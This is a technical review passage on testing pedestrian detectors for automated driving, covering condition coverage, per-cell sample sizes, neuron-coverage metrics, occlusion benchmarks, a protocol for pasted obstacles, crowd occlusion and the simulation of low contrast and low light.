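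### Filling the gaps

Real photographs are the most convincing way to fill a gap in a test set. Gladisch and colleagues suggest planning test drives to capture the missing combinations. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues point out that collecting real data takes time, depends on chance and can be dangerous in safety-critical situations. They propose using written requirements to identify the gaps and synthetic data to fill them.

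Simulation lets a tester create the exact combination of conditions that is missing. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka started with five images and six conditions, mostly about the road and other traffic. An optimisation program repeatedly chose the scenario that would cover the most uncovered pairs, and the CARLA simulator rendered each one before the program chose the next. After six new images, all the pairs were covered. Their tool can also pass the rendered scene through a network that makes it look more like a photograph.

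Editing existing pictures takes even less effort. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2021) generate test images by applying combinations of basic transformations to a picture. This works well for contrast and in-plane rotation, and a tester can add occlusion by pasting a bollard over someone's legs. It works much less well for body orientation, because a photograph of a man taken from the front doesn't show the back of his coat. The number of tests also multiplies when every cell has its own series of edits. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) note that a single robustness test involves thousands of runs of the network, and that existing tools lack a systematic way to explore and summarise robustness across combinations.

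Whichever method they use, testers should label each pedestrian as photographed, rendered or edited. If a cell contains only rendered people, its recall may not carry over to real pedestrians on the street.

New conditions often turn up after testing has begun. In another experiment, Gladisch and colleagues started with 420 road descriptions that covered every pair, then added road friction as a condition with four possible values. When all the original descriptions had normal friction, PICT had to add 63 new ones. When friction had varied at random from the start, the original descriptions were enough in nine of ten trials. For the same reason, it helps to vary clothing, luggage and umbrellas in simulated scenes even if no one plans to analyse them yet.

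Filling gaps also changes the mix of pedestrians in the test set. If the tester adds hundreds of heavily hidden pedestrians, the overall miss rate rises even though nothing on the street has changed. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which follows the coverage objectives of the European aviation regulator EASA, first checks whether the data reflect how often conditions occur in the ODD, and then whether all the combinations are present. It uses this order because data added after the first check would invalidate an earlier check for combinations. With plain counts, adding pedestrians cannot create a gap, but removing some to restore the balance can. A tester can avoid this conflict by using the enlarged set to report the miss rate for each cell, then weighting those rates by how often each cell occurs on the road to get an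 overall figure.

### Whether pairs are enough

The case for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software testing. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testers could find more than 90% of failures by covering combinations of two to four inputs. It also warns that a fault may appear only when more conditions occur together than the tester combined, and it treats such tests as a supplement to other tests, including random ones.

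The 90% may not carry over to detectors. A fault in ordinary code, such as a wrong branch, usually appears every time the inputs that trigger it occur together. A detector finds some heavily hidden people and misses others, so its weakness shows up as a miss rate. Its misses can also depend on combinations that nobody would have put on the list. In a simulated scene in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), a detector found both a car and a pedestrian when the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue. When both were white, it found the pedestrian but missed the car. When the car model was changed and both colors stayed white, it found the car but missed the pedestrian.

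*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that brittleness makes it difficult to argue from sampled scenarios that a test covers the ODD. It still considers combinatorial testing worthwhile, as does ISO/PAS 21448, a specification for the safety of driving functions. Pairwise coverage is best treated as a minimum, and conditions that plausibly make each other worse are worth testing in larger combinations. In the example above, occlusion, contrast and orientation together form only 36 combinations, which is manageable.

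### How many pedestrians a cell needs

One pedestrian in a cell shows that the cell is not empty, but gives almost no information about how well the detector performs there. Gladisch and colleagues can work with single examples because they are interested in each individual test, but a miss rate is an aggregate statistic and needs more examples per cell.

Suppose the detector finds all *n* people in a cell. If its true miss rate there is *p*, and each person is an independent trial, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

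$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| People in the cell, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 0.997% |

Claiming a miss rate below 5% therefore takes 59 people, and claiming one below 1% takes 299. Making the claim separately for each of the 108 cells takes 6,372 pedestrians at 5% or 32,292 at 1%. Repeating the 12-person design with 59 different groups would put at least 59 people in every pair using only 708 pedestrians, but would leave most cells empty.

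These are the minimum numbers, because they allow no misses. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 93 people if the detector misses one, and 124 if it misses two. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% should pass, but it would detect all 59 people only about 30% of the time. If the true miss rate were exactly 5% in all 108 cells, about five cells would still show no misses among 59 people by chance. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% in all the cells at once, the tester would need 150 people in each, again with no misses.

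The product rule in *k*-projection coverage does not fit these requirements well. A weight of 8 for every value requires about the right number of people per pair (64), but too few per single value (8) and too many per full cell (4,096). Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka also allow the largest weight to replace the product. With that rule and a weight of 59 for every value, each bin, pair and cell requires 59 people.

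All of these figures assume independent pedestrians. A woman who takes three seconds to cross the road appears in 60 frames at 20 frames per second, and 60 hits on her are closer to one success than to 60. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with a formula for the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

Here, *r* is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. Ten people with six frames each and a correlation of 0.8 count as about 12 independent pedestrians. Even with no misses, the upper bound is then about 22%, compared with 5% for 60 independent pedestrians. The safest rule is to count each person once per cell. This also applies to simulated people, since 59 pictures of the same six digital figures do not count as 59 independent pedestrians.

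### Covering the network's internal states

Condition coverage depends on a list that people wrote, and the list may omit something the network reacts to. Another approach needs no such list and measures how much of the network the test images exercise. It is based on code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests run.

The original version, neuron coverage, dates from 2017. A neuron is one of the units that compute the network's activations. For a network with neurons *M*, a set of test images *T* and an activation threshold *a*, neuron coverage is:

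$$NC(T)=\frac{\left|\{j\in M : \text{activation}_j(x)>a \text{ for some } x\in T\}\right|}{|M|}$$

The choice of threshold *a* can affect coverage more than the choice of images. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same input produces 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with 0.75.

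Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, tried the idea on person detection. They trained the detector YOLOv3 on about 10,000 images from CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes, and kept another 5,000 for finding failures. They altered some of these images with everyday changes to brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, followed by flips, tiny shifts and rescaling, and checked that each picture was still recognisable. They altered others with Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector produce large numbers of false boxes.

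A changed image counted as a failure if its average precision, a score that combines precision and recall over all score thresholds, fell to 60% or less of the original's (30% in other runs). For most of the models, the team also required the changed image to produce higher coverage than the original. They tried neuron coverage and two related measures that count neurons whose activations leave the range seen in training. Then they retrained the detector with the failures added to its training images.

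The search found several thousand failures, and retraining helped a great deal. The coverage requirement did not, as the average gains in average precision over the original detector show:

| Failures used for retraining | Tested on | Gain with coverage requirement | Gain without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday changes | Clean images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Everyday changes | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
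| Everyday changes | Attacked images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Attack | Clean images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Attack | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Attack | Attacked images | 63.5% | 67.2% |

These are relative gains, so 26% on clean images means a rise from 43% to about 55%. The coverage requirement gave better results in one of six comparisons, and only slightly. Each "without" average covers two models, so the differences may well be noise, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a benefit. The requirement can only discard failures that the simpler rule would have kept, so it helps only if the discarded failures are the less useful ones. Some of the overall gain may come from having more, and more varied, training images, since the comparison was with the original detector and not with one that received extra images at random.

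They also found that corrupting the test images reduced the original detector's average precision from 43% to 25%, while neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 fell only from 64.8% to 63.7%. A tester who looked only at coverage would not have noticed that the images had become much harder for the detector.

Harel-Canada and colleagues had already reached a similar result for other kinds of networks. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight models, six that classify small images and two that predict steering angles, using an attack designed to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more defects in only 2 of 64 results, and the relationship was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. Their defects were successful attacks,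 which are very different from failing to detect a pedestrian behind a van, so the experiment with YOLOv3 is more relevant.

### The defenders' reply

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that methods guided by internal coverage are less effective than attacks that follow the network's gradients, the directions in which its error grows fastest. But retraining on those attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage methods had found. Coverage methods may therefore find failures that the attacks miss, even if they find fewer overall.

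Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that the existing criteria correlate little with the quality of a test set, and blame the focus on single neurons. Their replacement, NLC, looks at a whole layer. It measures how widely each neuron's activations spread and how strongly neurons vary together, and averages the absolute values of these variances and covariances. For a layer *l* with *q* neurons, it is:

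$$NLC_l=\frac{1}{q^2}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\left|\mathrm{cov}(i,j)\right|$$

In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who invented it, NLC did better than older criteria. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not really a coverage measure, because it can fall when the tester adds images. If two images give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the score depends on the order of the images. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, order alone reduced the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. A count of pedestrians per cell cannot fall when images are added, and the tester can stop once every cell reaches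 a chosen number.

Some methods are hybrids. *CIT4DNN* uses a generative model to describe each image by a short list of numbers, then applies combinatorial testing to those numbers instead of to named conditions. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) checks whether a test set has images both near the centre of each class in the network's last layer and near the boundaries between classes. On test sets balanced in this way, the accuracy of two image classifiers fell by more than 70%. Both methods can find hard cases that are not on any list of conditions. However, like neuron coverage, they don't describe gaps as named conditions such as "heavily hidden, from behind", so a camera crew wouldn't know whom to film to fill them.

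### Matching the test set to activations on the road

Internal activations may be more useful after the detector goes into service, because the streets can differ from the test set and the vehicle usually has no ground-truth boxes for counting its misses. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (2020) combines *k*-projection coverage before release with a check during driving that records which neurons in a late layer are active and counts how many differ from the patterns stored in training. A large difference suggests that the image is unfamiliar, but the check does not provide a new miss rate.

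Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose a way to estimate one. The vehicle stores no images, only a histogram of the activations of each chosen neuron. The tester then removes as few images as possible from the labelled test set until its histograms resemble those from the road. For every neuron *i* and every histogram bin *j*, the two shares may differ by at most ε:

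$$\left|\frac{n_{\text{road}}(i,j)}{N_{\text{road}}}-\frac{n_{\text{test}}(i,j)}{N_{\text{test}}}\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Here, *n* is the number of images in the bin and *N* is the total. Finally, the tester recalculates the miss rate on the remaining images.

For example, a test set might have 1,000 images with one pedestrian each. One neuron responds weakly to 200 images, in which the detector misses 60 people, and strongly to the other 800, in which it misses 16. The miss rate is 7.6%. If weak responses make up 40% of the neuron's responses on the road, the tester removes 500 of the strong-response images to match that share. This leaves about 66 misses among 500 people, and the estimated miss rate rises to 13.2%. With many neurons, removing an image changes all their histograms at once, so the method uses an optimisation program to choose the images.

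So far, the evidence is a feasibility study on handwritten digits, with 20 neurons and a deliberately altered mix of digits. Street images are harder because one image may contain a dozen people, and when the detector misses someone in operation, there is no box to show where to read the activations. Histograms for the whole image may mostly reflect buildings and sky. Matching each neuron separately doesn't guarantee that the same combinations of activations occur, or that the miss rate is the same. Because the method only removes images, it cannot add a kind of pedestrian that the test set lacks.

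## Testing occlusion

Once the test set has enough partly hidden pedestrians, a tester can measure how fast recall falls as less of the body is visible. The result is hard to compare with published figures, because most of them refer to broad groups such as "partially" or "heavily" occluded, and each dataset defines those groups differently.

### What counts as heavy occlusion

The categories below come mostly from a survey of datasets in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022). CityPersons appears twice because Feifel and colleagues use different limits for it. All percentages show how much of the pedestrian is hidden.

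| Dataset | Low or none | Partial | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | 10–40% | 40–80% | over 80% |
| CityPersons (Gilroy) | – | up to 35% | 35–75% |
| CityPersons (Feifel) | up to 10% | 10–35% | over 35% |
| Caltech | – | 1–35% | 35–80% |
| TJU-DHD | – | up to 35% | over 35% |
| Multispectral Pedestrian | – | up to 50% | over 50% |
| Daimler Tsinghua | under 10% | 10–40% | 41–80% |
| KITTI | "fully visible" | "partially occluded" | "difficult to see" |

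A pedestrian who is 38% hidden has low occlusion in EuroCity Persons, partial occlusion in the Multispectral dataset and heavy occlusion in CityPersons. In KITTI, a set of German street scenes, the category depends on the annotator's judgment, because the labels have no percentages.

The upper limit also affects the miss rate. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people who are 35–75% hidden and 90% of those who are hidden further. If the second group makes up a fifth of all people who are more than 35% hidden, the "heavy" miss rate is 40% with Gilroy's limits and 50% with Feifel's.

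Results within one dataset are easier to compare, and they show that a detector's headline score is a poor guide to how well it handles occlusion. Feifel and colleagues list the published scores of ten detectors on CityPersons. Three of them, F2DNet, APD and BGCNet, have log-average miss rates between 8.7% and 8.8% on the "reasonable" subset, but their rates on heavily occluded people are 32.6%, 46.6% and 43.9% respectively.

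Those detectors date from 2022 or earlier. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained a newer one, YOLOv8x, on KITTI. It missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. In *Feature Calibration Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2022) quote much higher miss rates, above 50%, for people more than 35% hidden in Caltech. The difference can't show how much detectors have improved, because the figures come from different datasets, with different categories and possibly different numbers of false alarms.

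### Recall at ten levels of occlusion

Gilroy and colleagues built a benchmark to replace the broad categories with a finer scale. It has 820 people in 724 images, sorted into ten levels of occlusion from 0–9% to 90–99%, with at least 55 people in each level. Some people stand behind real obstacles, and the team pasted obstacles over others who were originally in full view.

The team measured occlusion with their own body-part method, which adds up the shares of body surface belonging to parts with visible joints. They checked complicated cases with very high occlusion by hand. They then ran seven detectors that do not specialise in pedestrians, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

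The main score was mean average precision (mAP), calculated here by taking the mean of the average precision at minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95. The score therefore falls when boxes fit less tightly, even if the detector still finds the same people.

| Detector | mAP, all levels | Behaviour as occlusion increases |
|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 0.533 | Highest mAP for people up to 80% hidden |
| SSDlite | 0.464 | Among the highest recall at high levels, very many false alarms |
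| SSD | 0.412 | Much the same as SSDlite |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.411 | Highest mAP above 80% hidden |
| R-FCN | 0.411 | Few false alarms |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.398 | Few false alarms |
| RetinaNet | 0.361 | Recall starts to fall clearly at about 30% hidden |

For most of the detectors, recall began to fall clearly only when people were more than 50% hidden. SSD and SSDlite kept a very high recall up to 60%, but they produced roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN. In one example image with a single target pedestrian, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, including a correct one with a score of 0.88. SSD returned 84, and its correct box scored 0.22. Both detectors count as finding the person, but a score threshold of 0.25 would remove SSD's correct box. Comparing SSD and Faster R-CNN at equal numbers of false alarms might well reverse their order.

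If the detection rate starts to drop near 50% occlusion, testers also need to check the boxes. When the true box covers the whole body and the detector draws a box around only the visible part, the IoU equals the visible share of the full box. Once more than half of the full box is hidden, the IoU falls below 0.5, and the scoring program records a miss even though the detector found the person. Detectors trained on COCO are prone to this because COCO's boxes cover only what is visible, while detectors trained on full-body boxes mostly avoid it. The median box from Onyenweaku and colleagues' KITTI-trained detector had almost exactly the right height at every occlusion level, but 15% of its boxes on largely occluded people were more than 10% too short.

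### What 55 people per level can show

For a recall *p* measured on *n* independent people, the approximate 95% margin is:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 55 people and a recall of 50%, the margin of error is ±13 percentage points, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. At a recall of 95% the margin is only about ±6 points, so the high recall at low occlusion is better established than the shape of the curve at higher occlusion. Neighbouring occlusion levels contain different people, and near 50% recall they have to differ by about 19 points before the gap is clearly more than chance. The claim that recall starts to fall at 50% occlusion, rather than at 40% or 60%, is therefore rough.

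The real margins are probably wider, because many of the images come from a re-identification dataset. Such datasets are meant for recognising the same person in different pictures, so they contain several pictures of each person. As with repeated video frames, these pictures are not independent, so 55 of them give less information than pictures of 55 different people would.

Because every detector saw the same images, a tester ranking two detectors can ignore the people on whom they agree. Say one detector finds 30 of 55 people and another finds 24. If the first finds nine people whom the second misses, and the second finds three whom the first misses, equally good detectors would split those 12 people at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. If instead the first finds everyone the second does plus six more, the figure is 3%. The totals alone therefore don't show whether a six-person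 lead is weak or fairly strong evidence that the first detector is better.

The overall scores are based on all 820 people, but SSD, Mask R-CNN, R-FCN and Faster R-CNN score within 0.014 of one another and are best treated as tied. CenterNet's lead of 0.069 is more likely to be real. Mask R-CNN ranks first when more than 80% of the person is hidden, but that ranking is based on only two occlusion levels. A tester would need 385 people per level to reduce the margin of error at 50% recall to ±5 percentage points.

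The ranking also changed with the dataset. When Gilroy and colleagues ran the same detectors on KITTI, Mask R-CNN came first overall. They attribute the change to other difficulties in KITTI's images, such as small, distant people and uneven light, which make it impossible to blame a miss on occlusion alone. Onyenweaku and colleagues likewise found that KITTI's occluded pedestrians were on average 16.9 metres away, compared with 13.2 metres for visible ones.

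### Which hidden body parts matter

An occlusion ratio is the same for a hidden head as for a hidden shin of equal area. For each of 17 joints and facial points, Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared the miss rate for people with that point hidden to the miss rate for people with it visible.

Averaged over eight detectors at a score threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 21.1 points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, 12.2 points higher when an upper-body joint was hidden and 4.7 points higher when a point on the head was hidden. The increase was largest for ankles and knees, at about 23 points, followed by hips at 18, elbows and shoulders at about 13, and wrists at 11. It was 6 points or less for the ears, eyes and nose. The pattern held for pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall.

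Joints are usually hidden together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any single joint. A parked car that covers someone's ankles often covers the knees too, so the same people appear in both comparisons. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people in full view and 40% of people standing behind cars, and the cars always hide both the knees and the ankles. Both comparisons then give a difference of 30 percentage points, but it is the same difference counted twice, and there is no way to divide it between the two joints.

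Part of the difference between the regions may simply be area. Gilroy's body-part method gives the surface share of each region, and the miss rates follow these shares surprisingly well:

| Region | Share of body surface | Average rise in miss rate per hidden joint |
|---|---|---|
| Lower torso and legs | 54% | 21.1 points |
| Upper torso and arms | 36% | 12.2 points |
| Head | 9% | 4.7 points |

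This comparison is only suggestive, since one hidden joint rarely means the whole region is hidden. The 21.1 points are not enough to conclude that detectors rely on legs in particular. The head figure is also harder to interpret, because some of the people with hidden eyes are facing away from the camera.

Hiding the left ankle raised the miss rate by 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN but by 32.9 for YOLOv12-X, a recent general-purpose detector trained on COCO. For the smaller YOLOv12-S, the increase was 32.7 points, which fell to 20.9 after further training on CityPersons. The switch from visible-part boxes to full-body boxes may explain some of that improvement. It can't explain everything, because MGAN's miss rate still rose by 31.8 points even though it was trained on CityPersons from the start.

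To test whether detectors depend on seeing the head, Gilroy and colleagues split their 820 people into 568 whose heads were visible and 252 whose heads were hidden. Three detectors got worse with increasing occlusion in both groups, so the team concluded that the detectors did not depend on the head. But this result shows only that occlusion matters whether or not the head is visible. Measuring the head's own effect requires comparing the two groups at the same level of occlusion. With the 252 people spread over ten levels, there are only about 25 in each, which gives a margin of error of up to ±20 percentage points.

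### Hiding the same person on purpose

Comparing occluded pedestrians with different, visible ones can confuse the effect of occlusion with other differences, because the occluded people may also appear smaller or darker, or be in a crowd. Pasting an obstacle over a visible pedestrian avoids this problem because the person, the distance and the light stay the same.

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, tested occlusion with KITTI images and a small YOLO network. They pasted a cardboard box over a pedestrian's upper body, as if the person were carrying it, or a brick wall over everything from the waist down. They trained two more networks, one on bounding boxes around the upper half of each pedestrian and one on bounding boxes around the lower half. The table gives the average precision for pedestrians.

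| Test images | Full-body network | Upper-body network | Lower-body network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Box over the upper body | 0.791 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| Wall over the lower body | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.638 |

Each half-body network did badly when its own half was hidden and fairly well otherwise. With the box in place, the lower-body network gave a higher score than the full-body network in 60% of the test samples. Henriksson and colleagues suggest running the half-body networks as a backup when the main network's score is low, though this takes extra computation.

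Hiding the upper body impaired the full-body network's detection more than hiding the lower body. The box, which hid the upper body, eliminated the detection or lowered its score by more than 0.5 in 8.3% of images, compared with 1.0% for the wall, which hid the lower body. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found the opposite with real occlusion.

One possible explanation is that low obstacles in real streets hide large parts of many people, whereas the pasted box and wall each covered roughly half. The training images may also matter. Gilroy and colleagues report that in Caltech the lower body is hidden far more often than the upper body. If KITTI is similar, the network was trained on many people behind low obstacles and few behind cardboard boxes. The experiment also used only one type of network and 314 images containing pedestrians, so 8.3% is about 26 images and 1.0% about three. It is too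 early to say which half of the body matters more. A better experiment would use the same obstacle at several heights and hide the same area each time.

### Whether pasted obstacles are a fair substitute

An obstacle can affect a network even when it covers only the half of the body that the network was not trained to detect. The lower-body network fell from 0.845 to 0.787 when the team pasted a box over the upper body. The box may have removed context or added unfamiliar edges. In another image, the full-body network missed a distant pedestrian at first and found him after the box was added.

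*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether artificial and real occlusion lead to the same ranking of models. It used image classification, in which a network names the object in a cropped picture without having to locate it. Fourteen models classified animals and other objects, some hidden by real obstacles and others by white boxes, black boxes, noise, zebra stripes or objects cut out of other photographs. The rankings were similar, and most models moved no more than one or two places. Plain boxes and cut-out objects came closest to real occlusion. Agreement was weaker when more than half of the object was hidden.

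A statistical test found that the six rankings agreed more than would be expected by chance. However, five of the six came from artificial obstacles, and agreement among those five could produce this result even if the sixth differed. Similar rankings also don't imply similar miss rates. A tester can reasonably use pasted obstacles to choose between two clearly different detectors, but estimating recall on the street requires testing on people hidden by real obstacles.

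Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In the same experiment, human volunteers correctly named 94.7% of the unoccluded objects but only 80.0% of those more than half hidden. The best model scored 94.0% and 77.2%. Obstacles with gaps, such as fences and leaves, were much harder for many of the models than for people. A test that uses only solid boxes would leave out such obstacles.

Gilroy's benchmark combines real and pasted obstacles at each level of occlusion. If the share of pasted obstacles differs between levels, some of the change in recall may come from the pasting. Reporting recall separately for the two kinds would show whether it does.

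### A protocol for pasted obstacles

The following procedure keeps the effect of hiding someone apart from the effect of editing the picture:

1. Choose pedestrians in full view who have masks and full-body boxes. Include those the detector misses in the unedited image, since leaving them out would inflate recall.
2. Cut obstacles that occur in the ODD, such as parked cars, bins, hedges and railings, out of photographs from similar cameras.
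3. Scale each obstacle to a distance slightly nearer than the person and stand its base on the ground.
4. Move it over the person until the mask formula gives the target, for example 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% hidden. Repeat from below, from the side and, where it makes sense, from above.
5. Match the obstacle's colour, sharpness and noise to the photograph and soften its outline.
6. Make a control image with the same obstacle next to the person, covering nothing.
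7. Run the detector on all versions at one threshold, with the full-body box as the true box throughout, and record the scores as well as the hits.
8. Count how many people the detector loses or gains between versions, then compare the recall at each level with that of people hidden by real obstacles.

Step 6 is easy to skip but changes the result. Suppose the detector finds 190 of 200 people in the original images, 184 with an obstacle beside them, and 150 with the obstacle hiding half of each person. The detection rate falls by 20 percentage points in total, of which 3 come from editing the image and 17 from the occlusion itself.

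The most common artefacts of pasting are a hard outline, light from the wrong direction, a missing shadow and an obstacle that is sharper than its surroundings. A detector may react to any of these. To reduce them, *On Occlusions in Video Action Detection* (2024) selects 900 everyday objects from 2,413 cut-outs and blends them softly into the video. Its benchmark also includes a set of real occlusions to validate the findings. *Delving into High-Quality Synthetic Face Occlusion Segmentation Datasets* (2022) applies colour transfer to hands pasted over faces and harmonises other pasted objects with the picture. Neither work is about pedestrian detection, but step 5 needs the same tools.

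Obstacles should also have a realistic position and size, since a bin floating at chest height or a car the size of a suitcase tests the detector on a scene that can't occur. They should differ from any artificial masks used to train the detector, or the test will be too easy. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that training with masked-out patches raised average precision on KITTI's hardest pedestrians by 4.1 points, while a similar technique on CityPersons brought no gain.

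A simulator avoids most of these artefacts because it renders the obstacle with the correct light and shadow. Onyenweaku and colleagues rendered 573 scenes twice in CARLA, with and without the obstacles, and obtained the exact visible share of each of 3,293 pedestrians. A tester could run a detector on both versions of each scene, although the pedestrians would be synthetic as well as the obstacles.

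For step 8, the tester needs photographs of people behind real obstacles, but many collections have boxes and no occlusion labels. Onyenweaku and colleagues find likely candidates by multiplying the height of a person's box in pixels by the smallest distance inside it, as estimated by a depth network. For visible people, the product is nearly the same at any range, because distant people look smaller. A car in front of someone lowers the smallest distance but not the height of a full-body box, so the product falls. On KITTI, with human-drawn boxes, a heavily hidden person had a lower product than a fully visible one in 88.8% of random pairs. This is good enough for deciding whom an annotator should look at first, but not for assigning the labels. The method also depends on the depth network, which needs checking for each new camera position.

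### People hidden by other people

In a crowd the obstacle is itself a pedestrian, which creates problems that a bin or a wall does not. Feifel and colleagues separated the two kinds of occlusion with Cityscapes' pixel labels. Of 932 occluded pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images, 438 were behind other people, 364 were behind objects or cut off by the edge of the image, and 130 were a mixture. Their measure for crowds divides the person's own pixels by all the pixels in the box that show any person:

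$$\phi_c=\frac{\text{pixels of this person in the box}}{\text{pixels of all people in the box}}$$

A person standing alone has a value of 1. A value below 0.5 means that most of the human pixels in the box belong to others. The published inequality for the rule is reversed and selects values above 0.5, so copying it would pick out people with few others around them.

Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, can make a detector miss a person in a crowd. If two boxes have the same size and one is shifted sideways by a fraction *d* of its width, their IoU is (1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*). With a suppression limit of 0.5, the program deletes the lower-scoring box, however high its score, whenever *d* is less than a third. For two people 180 pixels tall with CityPersons boxes, this happens when they are less than about 25 pixels apart. Raising the limit to 0.7 reduces that distance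 to 13 pixels but leaves more duplicates, which count as false alarms.

The network itself can also fail to separate people. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) presents a detector for dense crowds and compares its activation maps with a baseline network's on CrowdHuman. The baseline's activations for neighbouring people often merge into one diffuse patch, while the new detector's stay centred on each person. The maps are selected examples, so they don't show how common the failure is.

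A tester can tell whether the network missed a hidden person or non-maximum suppression removed the detection by saving the boxes before suppression. If suppression removed a well-placed box that scored above the threshold, the network detected the person, and the suppression limit is the first thing to adjust. If there was only one wide box over both people, or no box on the hidden person, changing the limit won't help.

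Matching is also difficult because a single box can overlap two people by more than 0.5. The usual rule assigns the box to the better fit, which may be the hidden person behind, and then counts the clearly visible person in front as missed. Feifel and colleagues therefore count a clearly visible person as found if any box overlaps them enough, even if it fits a hidden neighbour better. In tests with pasted people, the pasted person must also have a true box, or the scoring program will treat a correct detection as a false alarm.

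A crowd test should include people who are just emerging from behind others as well as those who stay hidden. If a detector misses a child behind a woman, a vehicle that brakes for the woman also avoids hitting the child as long as the two stay together, so the miss can seem less serious than one behind a parked car. But if the child runs out from behind her, the detector has to find someone it may not have detected in any earlier frame.

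## Testing contrast and low light

A person in full view can still be hard to detect if they barely stand out from the background. Low contrast and darkness can both cause this, but one can occur without the other. A foggy street at noon is bright but has low contrast, while a night street with lamps and black doorways has high contrast. Published results are hard to compare because "contrast" can mean three different things.

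### Three things called contrast

The contrast of a whole image is the spread of grey values over all its pixels, usually measured as their standard deviation. Fog or a dirty lens lowers the contrast and weakens every edge in the image. Halving an edge's strength roughly halves the response of the network's first filters, and a later layer may reduce that response to zero.

Contrast within the person's box depends partly on clothing. A white shirt above dark trousers creates an edge at the waist, and a face stands out from dark hair. Someone dressed all in black has few such edges, so the detector has little more than a silhouette, which may resemble a post.

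Contrast at the outline is the difference between a person and the background just beside them. When it is low, the edges of the legs and shoulders disappear, and the network may treat the person's coat as part of a wall behind them.

These three measures often give different results. The boy in the earlier example had medium contrast in his box because of a bright window, but only 10 grey levels separated him from the wall. At night, street lamps can give the whole image high contrast while a man in a dark coat has almost none at his outline. A tester who sorts night images by whole-image contrast could therefore put this man in the easy group.

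### Sorting real images or degrading clean ones

One test sorts real pedestrians by measured contrast or time of day and compares recall between the groups. The images are real, but the groups contain different people, as with naturally occluded pedestrians. Annotators can't draw boxes around people they can't see, so the darkest cases may be missing from the annotations, which would make recall at night look better than it is.

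The other design degrades clean images in graded steps. Testers can compare detection of the same person before and after degradation, as with pasted obstacles, and the ground-truth boxes stay valid. But the result depends on how well the simulation imitates a camera.

*DarkDriving* (2026) provides 9,538 aligned pairs of day and night images from a closed driving test field. A tester can use them to test a detector on the same scene in real daylight and real darkness, although a test field has less variety than a city.

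### Formulas for contrast and low light

To scale contrast, the tester moves every grey value *v* towards the image's mean μ by a factor *k* between 0 and 1:

$$v'=\mu+k\,(v-\mu)$$

Low light needs more steps, because grey values in a finished image are not proportional to the light that reached the sensor. Cameras brighten dark tones when they save a picture. The simulation first reverses this with an exponent of about 2.2, then multiplies the linear value *L* by a gain *g* below 1, adds noise *n*, and converts the result back:

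$$L=\left(\frac{v}{255}\right)^{2.2},\qquad L'=gL+n,\qquad v'=255\,\big[\min(1,\max(0,L'))\big]^{1/2.2}$$

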